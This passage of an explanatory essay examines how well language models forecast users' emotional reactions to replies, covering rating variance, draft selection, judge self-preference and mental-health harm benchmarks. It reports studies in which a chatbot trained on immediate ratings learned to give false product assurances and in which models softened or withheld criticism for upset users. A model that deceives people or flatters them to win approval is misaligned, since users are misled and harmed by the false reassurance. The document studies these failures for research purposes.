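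Noise and real change both make past reactions a less reliable guide to future ones. If a chatbot stores a user's reactions to its replies for a few weeks in spring, those records may be a poor guide to how similar replies will affect her in autumn. Her general mood would be easier to predict.

### Separating the reader from the reaction

When researchers have ratings from many readers of many texts, they can split each rating into parts. Let $Y_{it}$ be the rating that reader $i$ gives after text $t$. Then

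$$Y_{it} = \mu + T_t + R_i + I_{it} + e_{it}$$

- $\mu$ is the average rating across all readers and texts.
- $T_t$ is the text effect, or how much higher or lower readers in general rate this text.
- $R_i$ is the reader effect, or how much higher or lower this reader rates texts in general.
- $I_{it}$ is the text-by-reader interaction, or how much this reader's reaction to this text differs from what the text effect and reader effect would predict.
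- $e_{it}$ is error, such as a slip of the finger or a passing distraction.

Suppose three readers rate their distress from 1 to 7 after two replies, and ignore error for the moment.

| Reader | Reply A | Reply B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Ben | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Carla | 2 | 4 | −2 |

Ben rates both replies two points lower than Ana does, perhaps because he is calmer, in a better mood or more reluctant to pick high numbers. Reply A would still cause each of them two points more distress than Reply B, while Carla would find Reply A less distressing. A developer who wants to give each user the gentler reply needs to identify readers like Carla, and the difference between Ana and Ben doesn't help with that.

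Subtracting one rating from the other shows why:

$$Y_{iA} - Y_{iB} = (T_A - T_B) + (I_{iA} - I_{iB}) + (e_{iA} - e_{iB})$$

The reader effect $R_i$ cancels out because it is the same in both ratings. Apart from error, only the interaction can make the difference between the two ratings vary from person to person. This is also why forecasts of who will feel bad can be accurate without predicting emotional impact, as in the study by Moeck and colleagues.

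A person will have a high reader effect, $R_i$, if they react strongly to every text compared with reading nothing, or if they felt terrible before reading anything. To tell these cases apart, researchers need ratings taken without a text or after a neutral one.

Error causes a different problem when each reader rates a text only once. Suppose Carla gives a reply a single rating, one point higher than the text effect and her reader effect predict. The reply may mention an illness her father had, or she may have misread the scale. Researchers observe only the sum $I_{it} + e_{it}$ and can't know how much of it is interaction. Even across the whole sample, if this leftover part has a variance of 1, the interaction could account for any share of it, from none to all.

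Repeated ratings can separate a real interaction between reader and text from random error, because only the interaction should reappear. If readers rate every text twice and the leftover parts of the two ratings correlate at .4, about 40% of the leftover variance is interaction. But people remember what they read and how they answered, so the second rating isn't independent of the first. Researchers could instead use several texts of the same kind. If the same readers dislike five different replies that answer a worry with a question, random error is an unlikely explanation.

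### Ratings of news posts

For *iNews*, Hu and Collier (2025) collected the kind of data this equation applies to. They had 291 people in the UK each rate about 50 Facebook posts from British news outlets, covering 2,899 posts with about five readers per post. The readers reported valence, arousal and several other reactions, and answered a long survey about their age, politics, news habits, personality and emotional reactivity.

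Hu and Collier then calculated how much of the variance in arousal ratings they could explain with three statistical models.

| Information in the model | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Post | 13.1% |
| Post and 47 measured traits | 28.6% |
| Post and the reader's identity | 31.7% |

Adding the reader's identity increased the explained variance by 18.6 percentage points, so who gave a rating mattered more than which post it was for. The 47 traits account for most of this increase. Some of their contribution may be due to chance, because that many traits can fit quite a few accidental differences among 291 people.

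The extra 18.6 points measure the reader effect, as with Ana and Ben, because in these models a trait or identity shifts a reader's ratings by the same amount for every post. If older readers report more arousal, the model adds the same amount to their ratings of a war report and of a celebrity's wedding. So these figures don't show that people respond very differently to the same news.

The remaining 68.3% contains both the interaction and error. Readers rated each post only once, so we can't directly separate the two. People may differ greatly in which news affects them, or they may be inconsistent when they rate arousal.

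Arousal is also an unusually hard case. Hu and Collier found that agreement between readers was .47 for valence but only .15 for arousal, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. The post would probably explain more of the variance in valence than in arousal.

Hu and Collier asked 20 of the readers open questions about how they respond to news, and some described reactions that sound like real interactions between reader and text. One mentioned growing up during the Cold War. Another, from a working-class background, felt "kind of numb to some types of news" but was still moved by "people getting hurt for no reason." These accounts make it plausible that part of the unexplained 68.3% comes from such interactions, but they don't show how large that part is.

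### Predicting one reader's ratings

Hu and Collier also tested whether language models could predict the arousal ratings of 30 particular readers. Seven models predicted 579 ratings on the seven-point scale. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, did best. The researchers also gave it up to 32 of the same reader's ratings of other posts as examples. The table shows how often it predicted the exact rating from a written description of the post and from a screenshot.

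| Information about the reader | Written description | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.4% | 37.0% |
| Traits | 36.4% | 39.6% |
| 32 examples | 42.1% | 39.2% |
| Traits and 32 examples | 44.4% | 42.8% |

Giving Gemini the reader's traits always improved its accuracy, most of all when it had a written description and no examples. But with written descriptions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 31.4% to 27.5% when it received the reader's traits. Gemini did worse with only four examples than with none.

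The models look much more accurate if a prediction counts as correct when it is within one point of the reader's rating. Gemini then reaches 82% accuracy when given traits and screenshots but no examples. But most ratings are near the middle of the scale, and most models were within one point more than 70% of the time even without information about the reader. Hu and Collier point out that always guessing the average rating would probably do about as well as these models did without that information.

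The improvement from 32 examples has the same ambiguity as the variance figures. If a reader answers 4 for half of all posts, a model can learn this from her earlier ratings, predict 4 every time, and be right half the time without using the text of the posts. To show that a model can predict which posts affect her more, researchers would have to compare it with a rule that always predicts her most common rating. They could also subtract each reader's average from her ratings and test whether the model predicts the remaining differences.

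It is also unclear how much better a model could do. Suppose a reader's answers vary around her true feeling with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. A forecaster who knew exactly how she felt would then match her answer only about half the time, so 44% would be an excellent score, though it would be poor if readers were perfectly consistent. Having readers rate the same text more than once would help here too, by showing how much their answers vary.

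These models are about two years old, and newer ones may well do better. Models may also do better with richer information than a survey provides. Hu and Collier mention a 2024 project by Park and others that used long interviews to simulate 1,000 people. A reader's childhood during the Cold War would come up in an interview but probably not in a list of 47 traits.

### Whether personality data helps

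In *Persona-E2*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model on a different kind of reaction. They had 36 people read 3,111 short descriptions of events from news, social media and everyday life. After each one, the readers chose how they felt from six emotions, such as anger and joy, or neutral. They also took one personality test that measured the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and another that assigned Myers-Briggs types.

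Because all 36 people read every event, this dataset shows much more clearly than iNews how reactions to one text vary. But each person labelled an event only once, so error still can't be separated from the interaction between reader and event. The readers were all university-educated and between 18 and 25, which probably makes them more alike than the general public. On the other hand, the researchers selected events partly because a language model predicted that reactions to them would depend on personality, so people may disagree more about these events than about most texts.

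Readers with similar Big Five scores tended to agree with each other. The gap was largest in a group of only three people, where agreement was 61% within the group and 35% outside it. All six groups showed a gap in the same direction, including the largest, which had 11 people (49% against 41%). Shared habits could explain part of this. Groups with higher openness reacted neutrally to more emotional events, and people who often answer "neutral" will agree with each other on many events, whatever the events are about.

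Yang and colleagues then tested models on events where people in the same personality group mostly reacted alike, but different groups reacted differently. If personality data helps at all, it should help here. These are the results for GPT-5.1, the strongest model they tested.

| Information in the prompt | Correct first guess | Correct within two guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Event only | 29% | 49% |
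| Event and Big Five scores | 27% | 56% |
| Same, with step-by-step reasoning | 31% | 55% |

Random guessing among seven emotions would be correct 14% of the time with one guess and 29% with two. GPT-5.1 did better than that, but personality data hardly changed its first guesses. Its accuracy within two guesses improved more, which suggests that personality scores may help the model find a plausible emotion even when it ranks another one higher. However, the results by type of event add up to a sample of only 100, so changes of 2 to 7 percentage points could well be due to chance.

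The four smaller models were no more consistent. With Big Five scores in the prompt, two models' first guesses improved by 3 and 8 percentage points, while the other two models' guesses got slightly worse. The image study by Nowicki and colleagues also found only a small gain from telling models about the raters' backgrounds.

One reason may be that five personality scores contain little of what determines a reaction. They don't record that a reader has just argued with her sister, and such temporary circumstances are important in differential susceptibility theory. The worried user's conversation with the chatbot might reveal more about her likely reaction than a personality test would, but neither iNews nor Persona-E2 tests predictions made from a reader's own conversation.

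Another possible reason is that models rely on stereotypes. Yang and colleagues cite research on a "personality illusion", in which models imitate how a type of person is supposed to behave without reproducing how such people really respond. For example, a model might make a crude prediction about the reader effect, such as that every neurotic reader will find every sad story upsetting.

The models were much better at explaining their predictions convincingly. Five trained reviewers compared the explanations each model wrote when given the reader's Big Five scores, their Myers-Briggs type or no personality data. For GPT-5.1, they chose the Big Five version as the most plausible 70% of the time and as the most consistent with the reader's personality 79% of the time. The 79% isn't surprising, since the prompt described the reader's personality. But the Big Five scores had barely improved the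 model's first guesses. A model's detailed explanation of why a reply will hurt an anxious user may therefore sound right to a clinician even when the user would have felt something else.

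## What changes when the model forecasts its own output

A language model that forecasts how its own reply will make a user feel is likely to be too optimistic, especially if it chose that reply because the forecast was good. A direct test would compare the model's forecast with the feelings the user reports after reading the reply. Such tests seem to be rare, so most of the evidence for this optimism is indirect, such as studies of models judging text and of chatbots trained on users' approval.

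### The closest test so far

*SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing a model on its own output. 109 employees of a large technology company had 695 conversations with chatbots based on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2, about 30% of them about personal issues. Users rated their mood before and after each conversation, and afterwards rated the empathy of each reply from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). GPT-4o then read 672 of the conversations and estimated the user's average empathy rating for each one.

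GPT-4o's estimates correlated .37 with the users' ratings. After rounding, they matched the ratings exactly 48.7% of the time, but always guessing "very good" would have matched 47% of the time. Suh and colleagues also report that 96% of the estimates were within one point, but always guessing "good" would have been within one point for 97% of the conversations. The correlation is better evidence that the estimates reflected real differences between conversations, because a constant guess can't produce a positive correlation.

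This study didn't test self-forecasting, because GPT-4o hadn't written the replies and it read each conversation to the end, including what users wrote back. Those later messages should make the task easier than a real forecast. Users also rated empathy, and someone can find a reply empathic without feeling better. Researchers could use the mood ratings to test forecasts of how users' feelings changed, but without a comparison group they couldn't separate a reply's effect from improvement that would have happened anyway.

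### Picking the best of eight drafts

Suppose a chatbot drafts eight replies to the user whose friend hasn't answered. It forecasts how much each would reduce her distress and sends the one with the highest forecast. The true effects of the drafts have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The forecast errors also have a standard deviation of 0.5 and are zero on average. Both follow a bell curve and are independent of each other, so the forecasts have a standard deviation of

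$$\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.71$$

The highest of eight draws from a bell curve averages 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen reply's predicted advantage over an average draft is about $1.42 \times 0.71 \approx 1.0$ points.

A draft can get a high forecast because it is good or because the forecast erred in its favour. Here draft quality and forecast error vary equally, so each accounts for half of the predicted advantage, and the true advantage is only about 0.5 points. The model therefore overpredicts the effect of the reply it sends by half a point. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and it occurs even though the forecasts for all eight drafts are right on average.

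The choice is still worth making. A random draft would have no advantage on average, and a perfect forecaster would gain 0.71 points.

| Number of drafts | Predicted advantage | True advantage | Advantage with perfect forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

More drafts lead to better replies but also to larger overpredictions. The calibration slope in this example is 0.5, so a developer who knew the slope could remove the bias by halving the predicted advantages, but she would need measured reactions to estimate it. If the model also exaggerates effects in general, as GPT-4 did with survey experiments, the chosen reply's forecast will be even further off.

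Drafts from the same model may also be too similar for the choice between them to matter much. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,265 replies that six models wrote to people seeking support on Reddit. One template fitted 83% to 90% of the replies in one sample and 60% to 83% in another. It usually starts by paraphrasing and validating the person's feelings, then moves on to advice or information. If the true effects of eight similar drafts had a standard deviation of 0.25 points, and forecast errors were the same as before, the draft with the highest forecast would have a predicted advantage of 0.8 points and a true advantage of 0.16.

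### Favouring its own writing

Models that grade text often prefer their own writing. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) calls this self-preference bias, and *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found it in models that judge images along with text. A model that scores its own writing highly isn't necessarily biased, because the writing may be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes several attempts to separate bias from real differences in quality, including one that used tasks with verifiable answers. Some of the studies it reviews also found that judges favour models from their own family or models that behave similarly.

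A model may favor its own text partly because the text is familiar. *Who Judges Matters* cites research that links self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. A model usually finds its own phrasing predictable, so it may overestimate how natural that phrasing will seem to a reader. Knowing or being told who wrote a text could also affect the forecast. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that authorship labels can bias a judge in either direction.

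These studies are about judgments of quality, and the bias may not carry over to forecasts of feelings. If it does, it will cause a different problem from the optimizer's curse. Suppose a model overpredicts the comfort of everything it writes by 0.3 points. This doesn't affect its choice among its own drafts, because all their forecasts are too high by the same amount. But if a counsellor's standard message would comfort the user 0.2 points more than the model's best draft, the model will wrongly rate its draft 0.1 points higher than the counsellor's message.

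Measuring users' reactions would let researchers separate self-preference from real differences in quality. Suppose a model predicts that its own replies reduce distress by 0.8 points and another model's by 0.5, but users report reductions of 0.6 and 0.5. The model's replies are better by 0.1 points, and self-preference accounts for the other 0.2 points of the predicted 0.3-point difference.

A developer might instead ask a second model to check the forecast. This works if the second model makes different mistakes. In the example with eight drafts, a second forecaster whose errors were unrelated to the first's would be right on average about the chosen reply. If the two forecasters' errors had a correlation of .8, the second would still overpredict the reply's effect by about 0.4 points.

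Models seem to share some errors. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that model judges' ratings of a model's behaviour agreed with the model's self-description, while human ratings of the same behaviour did not. Averaging over several judges reduces errors specific to one judge, but not errors they all make. The second model is therefore useful as a comparison but can't replace the user's own report.

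### Approval now and approval later

A chatbot that sends its first draft avoids the optimizer's curse, but its training has already favoured replies that scored well. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies and a separate model learns to predict which they prefer. Training then adjusts the chatbot to write replies that this model scores highly. If people compare the replies right after reading them, the training rewards whatever pleases them at that moment. They may prefer a reply that tells the worried user her friend is surely just busy, even if she learns on Friday that the friend was angry with her.

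In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with a shopping chatbot. The chatbot had information about the features of three products that the customer lacked. Training on immediate ratings taught it to give false assurances, such as claiming that a television had 8K resolution. The researchers trained a second version using what they call hindsight simulation, in which a model simulates what the customer buys and whether it meets her needs, and the evaluator rates the conversation only after learning the outcome.

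Two hundred people then each shopped with one of the two versions. They rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 right after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met their requirements, and everyone gave a second rating.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
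| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings barely reflected the difference, so a model that forecast them perfectly would not have helped in choosing between the two versions.

Liang and colleagues explain this by noting that an immediate rating reflects what the customer believes will happen, which the chatbot can influence, while a rating made with hindsight reflects whether the television has 8K resolution, which the chatbot can't change. The simulation can contain errors without rewarding false promises, as long as the errors don't depend on what the chatbot says.

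This condition is harder to meet for emotional support. A reply affects what the user does next and how she feels about it, so the simulation has to include the effects of the chatbot's words. It would also have to predict how she feels on Friday, which is the kind of forecast developers are unsure about. Hindsight still helps with false reassurance about facts, but the shopping study doesn't show that it would work for comfort in general.

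Developers can also train chatbots on simulated feelings. *RLVER* (2025) rewards a chatbot for improving a simulated user's emotion score. The easier version of this user may respond well to general encouragement, while the harder version responds only when the chatbot addresses what she wants from the conversation. *EIBench* (2026) tracks a simulated user's anger and trust after each reply and tells the simulator not to let one nice line reduce anger by much. *EmoHarbor* (2026) has one model generate the user's thoughts, another write her messages and a third evaluate the conversation from her point of view. All three use a model's forecast instead of a measured reaction, so a chatbot could learn to satisfy the simulator without getting better at helping people.

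Simulated users are also easier to please. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on customer-service tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, showed too little frustration and gave more positive feedback. GPT-5.1's overall ratings of the assistant were too high by 18% of the scale. More capable models didn't reliably simulate users more realistically. A bias towards positive feedback would matter both for people asking an airline for a refund and for people worried about a friendship, although the two groups differ.

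### Approval from people who didn't receive the reply

Research on empathic replies often relies on outside raters, who tend to like what models write. In the first study by Gueorguieva and colleagues, raters scored models' replies to Reddit posts between 4.14 and 4.20 for empathy, and human replies 3.71. The people who wrote the posts didn't rate the replies. An outside rater may also like a reply template after seeing it a few times, but a regular user could see it every evening.

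In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) tested how well different kinds of raters agree. Some questions required a forecast, such as how understood a reply would make the recipient feel. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Across all the questions, the median agreement between experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro was .60, about as high as agreement among the experts.

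The researchers also had ratings of some replies from the people who had received them. On six questions, the experts' median agreement with these recipients was .11, compared with .33 for crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online). A model that reproduced the experts' ratings perfectly would therefore predict these recipients' ratings very poorly.

The recipients' ratings also have flaws. Kumar and colleagues suggest that recipients and crowdworkers may both give generous ratings to be polite, which would increase their agreement without reflecting any shared insight. But a forecast of how someone feels has to be tested against that person's report, even if the report is noisy. Experts may be better judges of whether a reply follows good practice, but that is separate from how the recipient feels.

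Outside ratings also depend a lot on the rater. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), differences between raters explained 31% of the variance in ratings of emotional empathy, while differences between texts explained only 11%. People gave the same advice lower scores when it was labeled as written by an AI. Chatbot users normally know they are talking to a machine, so raters who don't know that a machine wrote the text may be too optimistic about how users will react.

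### Softer answers for upset users

A model can judge a person differently when that person is the user. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, gave seven models 200 Reddit posts in which people described a conflict and wondered whether they had behaved badly. The models responded to each post first as a story about an unnamed narrator and then as a message from a user. If a model criticised the narrator but not the user, the researchers counted this as sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear.

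When they replied to the user, the models withheld between 28% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46% (Llama 3.3) of the criticisms they had made of the narrator. They rarely added criticism. Llama, for example, criticised the user in only 4% of the cases in which it had not criticised the narrator.

Some of this difference may come from the method. The first prompt asked for a comment on the narrator's actions, while the second contained only the post, so some models may not have read it as a request to judge those actions. A reply that expressed sympathy without judging counted as not criticising the user.

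That objection doesn't apply to the study's other main result, because the researchers kept the user's message the same and changed only the description of the user's mood. The share of withheld criticism rose by an average of 12.9 percentage points when they described the user as lonely, 10.3 points when distressed, and 7.8 points when joyful. So any mention of feelings seems to soften the answer, and negative feelings soften it somewhat more. On posts about unpopular opinions, models told that the user was upset often avoided taking a position, so a softened reply could look balanced.

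Li and colleagues didn't measure how users felt, and a softer reply may well be what an upset person needs. Their results matter for self-forecasting because a forecast can be sycophantic too. If the worried user asks whether the chatbot's honest opinion will upset her, the answer is also a message to her, so the model may soften it. A developer would probably get a more candid forecast by asking about an unnamed reader in a separate prompt, although this study tested moral judgments and opinions rather than forecasts.

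### What the model can't know

Users in *SENSE-7* often judged replies by expectations they had never mentioned. One gave a low rating because the chatbot hadn't suggested any videos, though the user hadn't asked for any. The same user typed "simple steps to adopt", meaning leadership skills, and got advice about adopting a child. The chatbot couldn't have forecast these reactions reliably from the conversation alone, and writing the reply gave it no extra information about the user.

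A chatbot may not know how the user feels before it replies, and this matters a great deal for forecasting how the user will feel afterwards. In *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation*, Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) tried to forecast how annotators would rate a speaker's emotions in recorded conversations between two people. Using the speaker's previous rating as the forecast for the next turn scored .63, where 1 is a perfect match. The best model that worked directly from words and sound scored .14.

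That comparison is unfair, because only the simple rule had the speaker's previous rating. But when Wen and colleagues gave a model that rating, it scored .63, the same as the rule, so its training had added almost nothing. The rule fails when the previous state is unknown: when the researchers had a model estimate it from what the speaker said, the score fell from .63 to .07. A chatbot may learn more by asking the user how she feels than by trying to infer it.

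Always forecasting no change can be accurate, but it doesn't help a chatbot choose a reply, because every draft gets the same forecast. Choosing requires predicting which reply will change the user's feelings, and in which direction. Wen and colleagues' models predicted slightly better than chance whether a speaker's emotion was about to change. They couldn't predict the direction, and two or three turns ahead they were right only 42% to 44% of the time. These were small trained models, and the annotators' labels may differ from what the speakers felt, so a large language model might do better with real users.

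### After the forecast

A forecast usually covers only one reply, but the conversation continues. The question about the friend's week might make the user more anxious for a minute and then help her remember that her friend has exams. Whether the reply helps depends partly on what the chatbot writes next. *Hi-EF* (Wang, Mai and colleagues, 2026) defines emotion forecasting around this kind of influence, in which each person's emotions depend on what the other expresses.

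Continuing the conversation also gives the chatbot a chance to correct its mistakes. One user in *SENSE-7* was worried about several projects and received seven suggestions. When the user called this "kind of overwhelming", the chatbot apologised and sent three more, and the user rated that reply as poor. The chatbot didn't need to forecast this reaction, because the user had just said what was wrong. Conversations with at least one poor reply got overall empathy ratings about 0.66 points lower on the five-point scale, after adjusting for other factors. A model can therefore forecast the reactions to most of its replies correctly and still miss the one that spoils the conversation.

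A model could look further ahead by simulating the user's answers. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compared simulated answers with real users' answers at the same point in a conversation. Real users' pushback depended on whether the assistant had challenged or endorsed their view. The main GPT simulator varied its pushback far less and tended to repeat its request, though another GPT simulator and two Claude simulators came closer to real users. A chatbot that relied on the main GPT simulator would underestimate how much pushback a challenging reply could provoke.

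The chatbot can also influence whether its forecast comes true. If it has predicted that the user will feel better, it can keep encouraging her until she says so. To test a forecast about a single reply, researchers have to ask the user how she feels before the chatbot writes again.

### How to test self-forecasting directly

A direct test could go like this:

1. A user writes about something that is troubling her and rates her distress from 1 to 5.
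2. The model writes a reply. In a separate prompt that the user never sees, it forecasts her distress after this reply and after a control reply, such as a short message that acknowledges her problem and invites her to say more. The researchers save both forecasts.
3. The researchers randomly send her one of the two replies. Both appear under the chatbot's name.
4. She rates her distress again before the conversation continues, and once more a few days later.

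*Information-Matched Auditing of Conversational Emotion-Shift Forecasting* (2026) requires that a forecast use only what was known when the forecaster committed to it, a rule that would apply here. It also distinguishes the emotion in the next turn from the emotion when the same person next speaks. In a chat, the turn after the user's message belongs to the chatbot, so only the user's own next report is relevant.

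Let $X_i$ be user $i$'s distress before the reply and $Y_i$ her distress afterwards. $F_i$ is the predicted impact, which is the forecast for the model's reply minus the forecast for the control. $D_i$ is 1 if she received the model's reply and 0 if she received the control. The researchers could then fit

$$Y_i = \alpha + \beta X_i + \eta F_i + D_i(a + bF_i) + e_i$$

Accurate forecasts would give $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. If the model predicts large effects for users who would have calmed down anyway, $\eta$ captures this and $b$ stays near zero. An ordinary correlation between forecasts and later distress would combine what $\eta$ and $b$ measure separately.

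Researchers should compare the model's forecasts with a constant guess, human forecasts and a second model's forecasts. A constant guess predicts the same impact for everyone, so a model beats it only by predicting which replies work better or for whom. The human forecasters and the second model should read the same conversation and the same two replies, without knowing which one the user received. If both models forecast the effects of their own and each other's replies, researchers can also measure self-preference.

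A study could measure the optimizer's curse by having the model write eight drafts for each user and forecast the effect of each. Some users would get the draft with the best forecast, others would get a random draft, and the rest would get the control. If the earlier example is realistic, the model will overpredict the effect of the draft with the best forecast by about half a point more than that of the random draft.

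The test would need many users. Suppose the model's reply reduces distress by 0.2 points more than the control, and second ratings vary by 0.8 points around what the first rating predicts. Researchers would need about 500 users for an 80% chance of detecting the average effect. If the model correctly predicts an effect of 0.3 points for half of the users and 0.1 for the other half, researchers would need about 2,000 users for the same chance of confirming that difference.

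## How harm benchmarks turn predicted distress into scores

A harm benchmark puts a model into a fixed set of test situations and scores its replies. The main benchmarks for mental-health conversations mostly score whether a reply does things that clinicians consider helpful or harmful. They don't forecast how upset a user would be, so the prediction about the user is built into the scoring rules. Raters agree fairly well about what a reply contains and much less about whether it would be good for the person reading it. Even when they agree, they can all be wrong about how replies affect users.

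### From one message to a league table

Suppose the user whose friend hasn't answered says in another message that everyone would be better off without her. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. The table shows, step by step, how the benchmark processes a message like hers.

| Step | What happens | What this assumes about a real user |
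|---|---|---|
| User's message | A clinician or crisis counsellor writes the user's side in advance | She would write like this, and her next message wouldn't depend on the reply |
| Reply | Each model answers three times | Her own chatbot would answer similarly |
| Rubric | A clinician approves 6 to 20 criteria for a good reply and weights them by importance | A reply that meets them would help her |
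| Ratings | For 75 of the conversations, three clinicians mark which criteria the replies meet | She would read the reply much as they do |
| Combining | The majority decides | One answer is right for most readers |
| Model judge | Three models that agree well with the clinicians mark all the replies | The judges don't miss anything that matters to her |
| League table | The researchers average each model's scores | Users of a higher-ranked model fare better |

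A reply's score is the share of the rubric's total weight that it earns:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i \ell_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $\ell_i$ is 1 if the reply meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the rubric gives 18 points for naming a crisis line, 12 for recognising that the user may be suicidal and 5 for mentioning that the writer is an AI. A reply that meets only the first two criteria scores 30/35, or 86%. A warm reply that meets only the second scores 34%. The formula doesn't include the user's distress. The clinician who gives the crisis line 18 points presumably expects it to help, but nobody records how much, or for which users.

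The scripted user also can't react. Rein and colleagues check that her next message still makes sense after each model's reply, but a good reply can't calm her down. Simulated users can react. In the SIM-VAIL benchmark (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*), a Claude model played users with vulnerabilities such as depression, mania or a fear of abandonment. Clinicians rated 80% of the exchanges they read as broadly plausible or better. But the model playing the user had instructions to draw out a bad reply, so these conversations aren't typical. And a message can be plausible even if few real users would have reacted that way.

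A Gemini model drafted most of the DistressBench criteria from clinicians' notes. The clinicians then reworded 88.5% of the drafts and added 1,731 criteria. The drafting prompt contained a fixed list of topics, which put a criterion about disclaimers into every conversation. The median model met only 8.3% of the disclaimer criteria, so the fixed list accounts for some of the gap between the median model's overall score (71.4%) and that of the clinicians' reference replies (98.7%).

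Muse Spark 1.2 ranked first, with a score of 88.4%. Its typical reply was 747 words long, against 320 for the median model, and longer replies have more chances to meet a criterion. When Rein and colleagues adjusted for length, it fell to seventh. The adjustment may be too harsh, since a safety plan takes many words, but a user in crisis may not read 747 of them. Only 11 of the 24 gaps between neighbouring models in the original ranking were statistically reliable.

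The scoring method can matter more than the choice of prompts. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested 13 models on five benchmarks of general misuse, such as fraud, and scored the replies to each benchmark's prompts with all five benchmarks' methods. Changing the scoring method shifted the models' results more than changing the prompts did, though the sample was too small to be sure. For one set of prompts, the benchmark's own method labelled 97% of replies unsafe, while another benchmark's method labelled only about 12% of them unsafe. One model's rank varied by nine places.

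### What current benchmarks score

Benchmarks that all claim to measure harm can score quite different things:

- expected distress, or how bad the user would feel;
- the severity and likelihood of harm;
- clinical appropriateness, or whether a reply follows good practice;
- forbidden behaviour, such as encouraging a delusion.

The simulated user's anger in EIBench is the closest thing to a score for expected distress. DistressBench and VERA-MH instead score clinical appropriateness. Rein and colleagues describe VERA-MH as the benchmark most similar to DistressBench. VERA-MH uses one rubric for all its personas, which clinicians designed to represent people in crisis, while DistressBench has a separate rubric for each conversation.

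SIM-VAIL mostly scores unwanted behaviour. A model judge rates each reply from 1 to 10 on 13 dimensions, including whether it validates unhealthy beliefs, invites dependence or helps plan something risky. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that looks for 28 kinds of harmful counselling, such as blaming the client or making her doubt her own experience, and rates their severity from 1 to 5. A rating of 2 or more counts as a failure, although 2 is labelled "Minimal Concern". The eight models failed in 91% to 99.7% of tests. However, the simulated client kept changing its approach until the judge found a failure or the attempts ran out, so these rates don't measure how often ordinary users come to harm.

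For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 possible requests to a chatbot, rather than its replies, from 0 to 100. The benchmark tests whether models can predict these ratings, including those of particular people. GPT-5's predictions for individuals were off by an average of 19.5 points when it was given 100 of the person's own ratings, and 25.6 points when it was given only group averages. As with the news posts, some of this improvement may come from learning how high a person's ratings usually are.

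The researchers also validated their benchmarks in different ways.

| Benchmark | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DistressBench | Judge panel with individual clinicians | Kappa of .73 (.64 between clinicians) |
| SIM-VAIL | Model judge with individual clinicians | Correlation of .49 (.41 between clinicians) |
| MHSafeEval | Model judge with two experts | Kappa of .33 and .39 |
| PluriHarms | Intended harmfulness of requests with people's ratings | Correlation of .59 |

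Lee and colleagues call their judge's agreement with the experts strong because the judge matched one expert on 87% of dialogues and the other on 80%. Based on their figures, though, the first expert considered about 90% of the dialogues harmful, so a judge that always answered "harmful" would have matched that expert slightly more often. Kappa is much lower because it corrects for agreement expected by chance. When a second model judged the same chatbots' replies, it agreed with the original judge on 41% to 62% of them, depending on the chatbot, compared with the 50% expected if both judges had flipped coins.

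In 35% of the DistressBench conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising a crisis, it missed at least one criterion for pointing the user to help. A group that includes VERA-MH's developers found the same kind of gap with different conversations, a different rubric and a different judge, so the gap is probably not specific to one benchmark. When Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations, 94.5% still offered some route to human help, so a missed criterion usually meant incomplete advice rather than no route to help.

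### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

All these scores depend on the judgement of experts or other raters. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested how far experts agree. They wrote messages from imaginary users about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, eating disorders and ADHD, and collected 90 replies each from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then each independently rated all 360 replies on eight five-point scales, without knowing which model had written each reply. Two scales covered the severity and likelihood of harm, and the other six covered qualities such as empathy, correctness and boundaries (how clearly the reply explained the model's limits). On every scale, 5 was the best rating.

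The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{reply}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{reply}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rater}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

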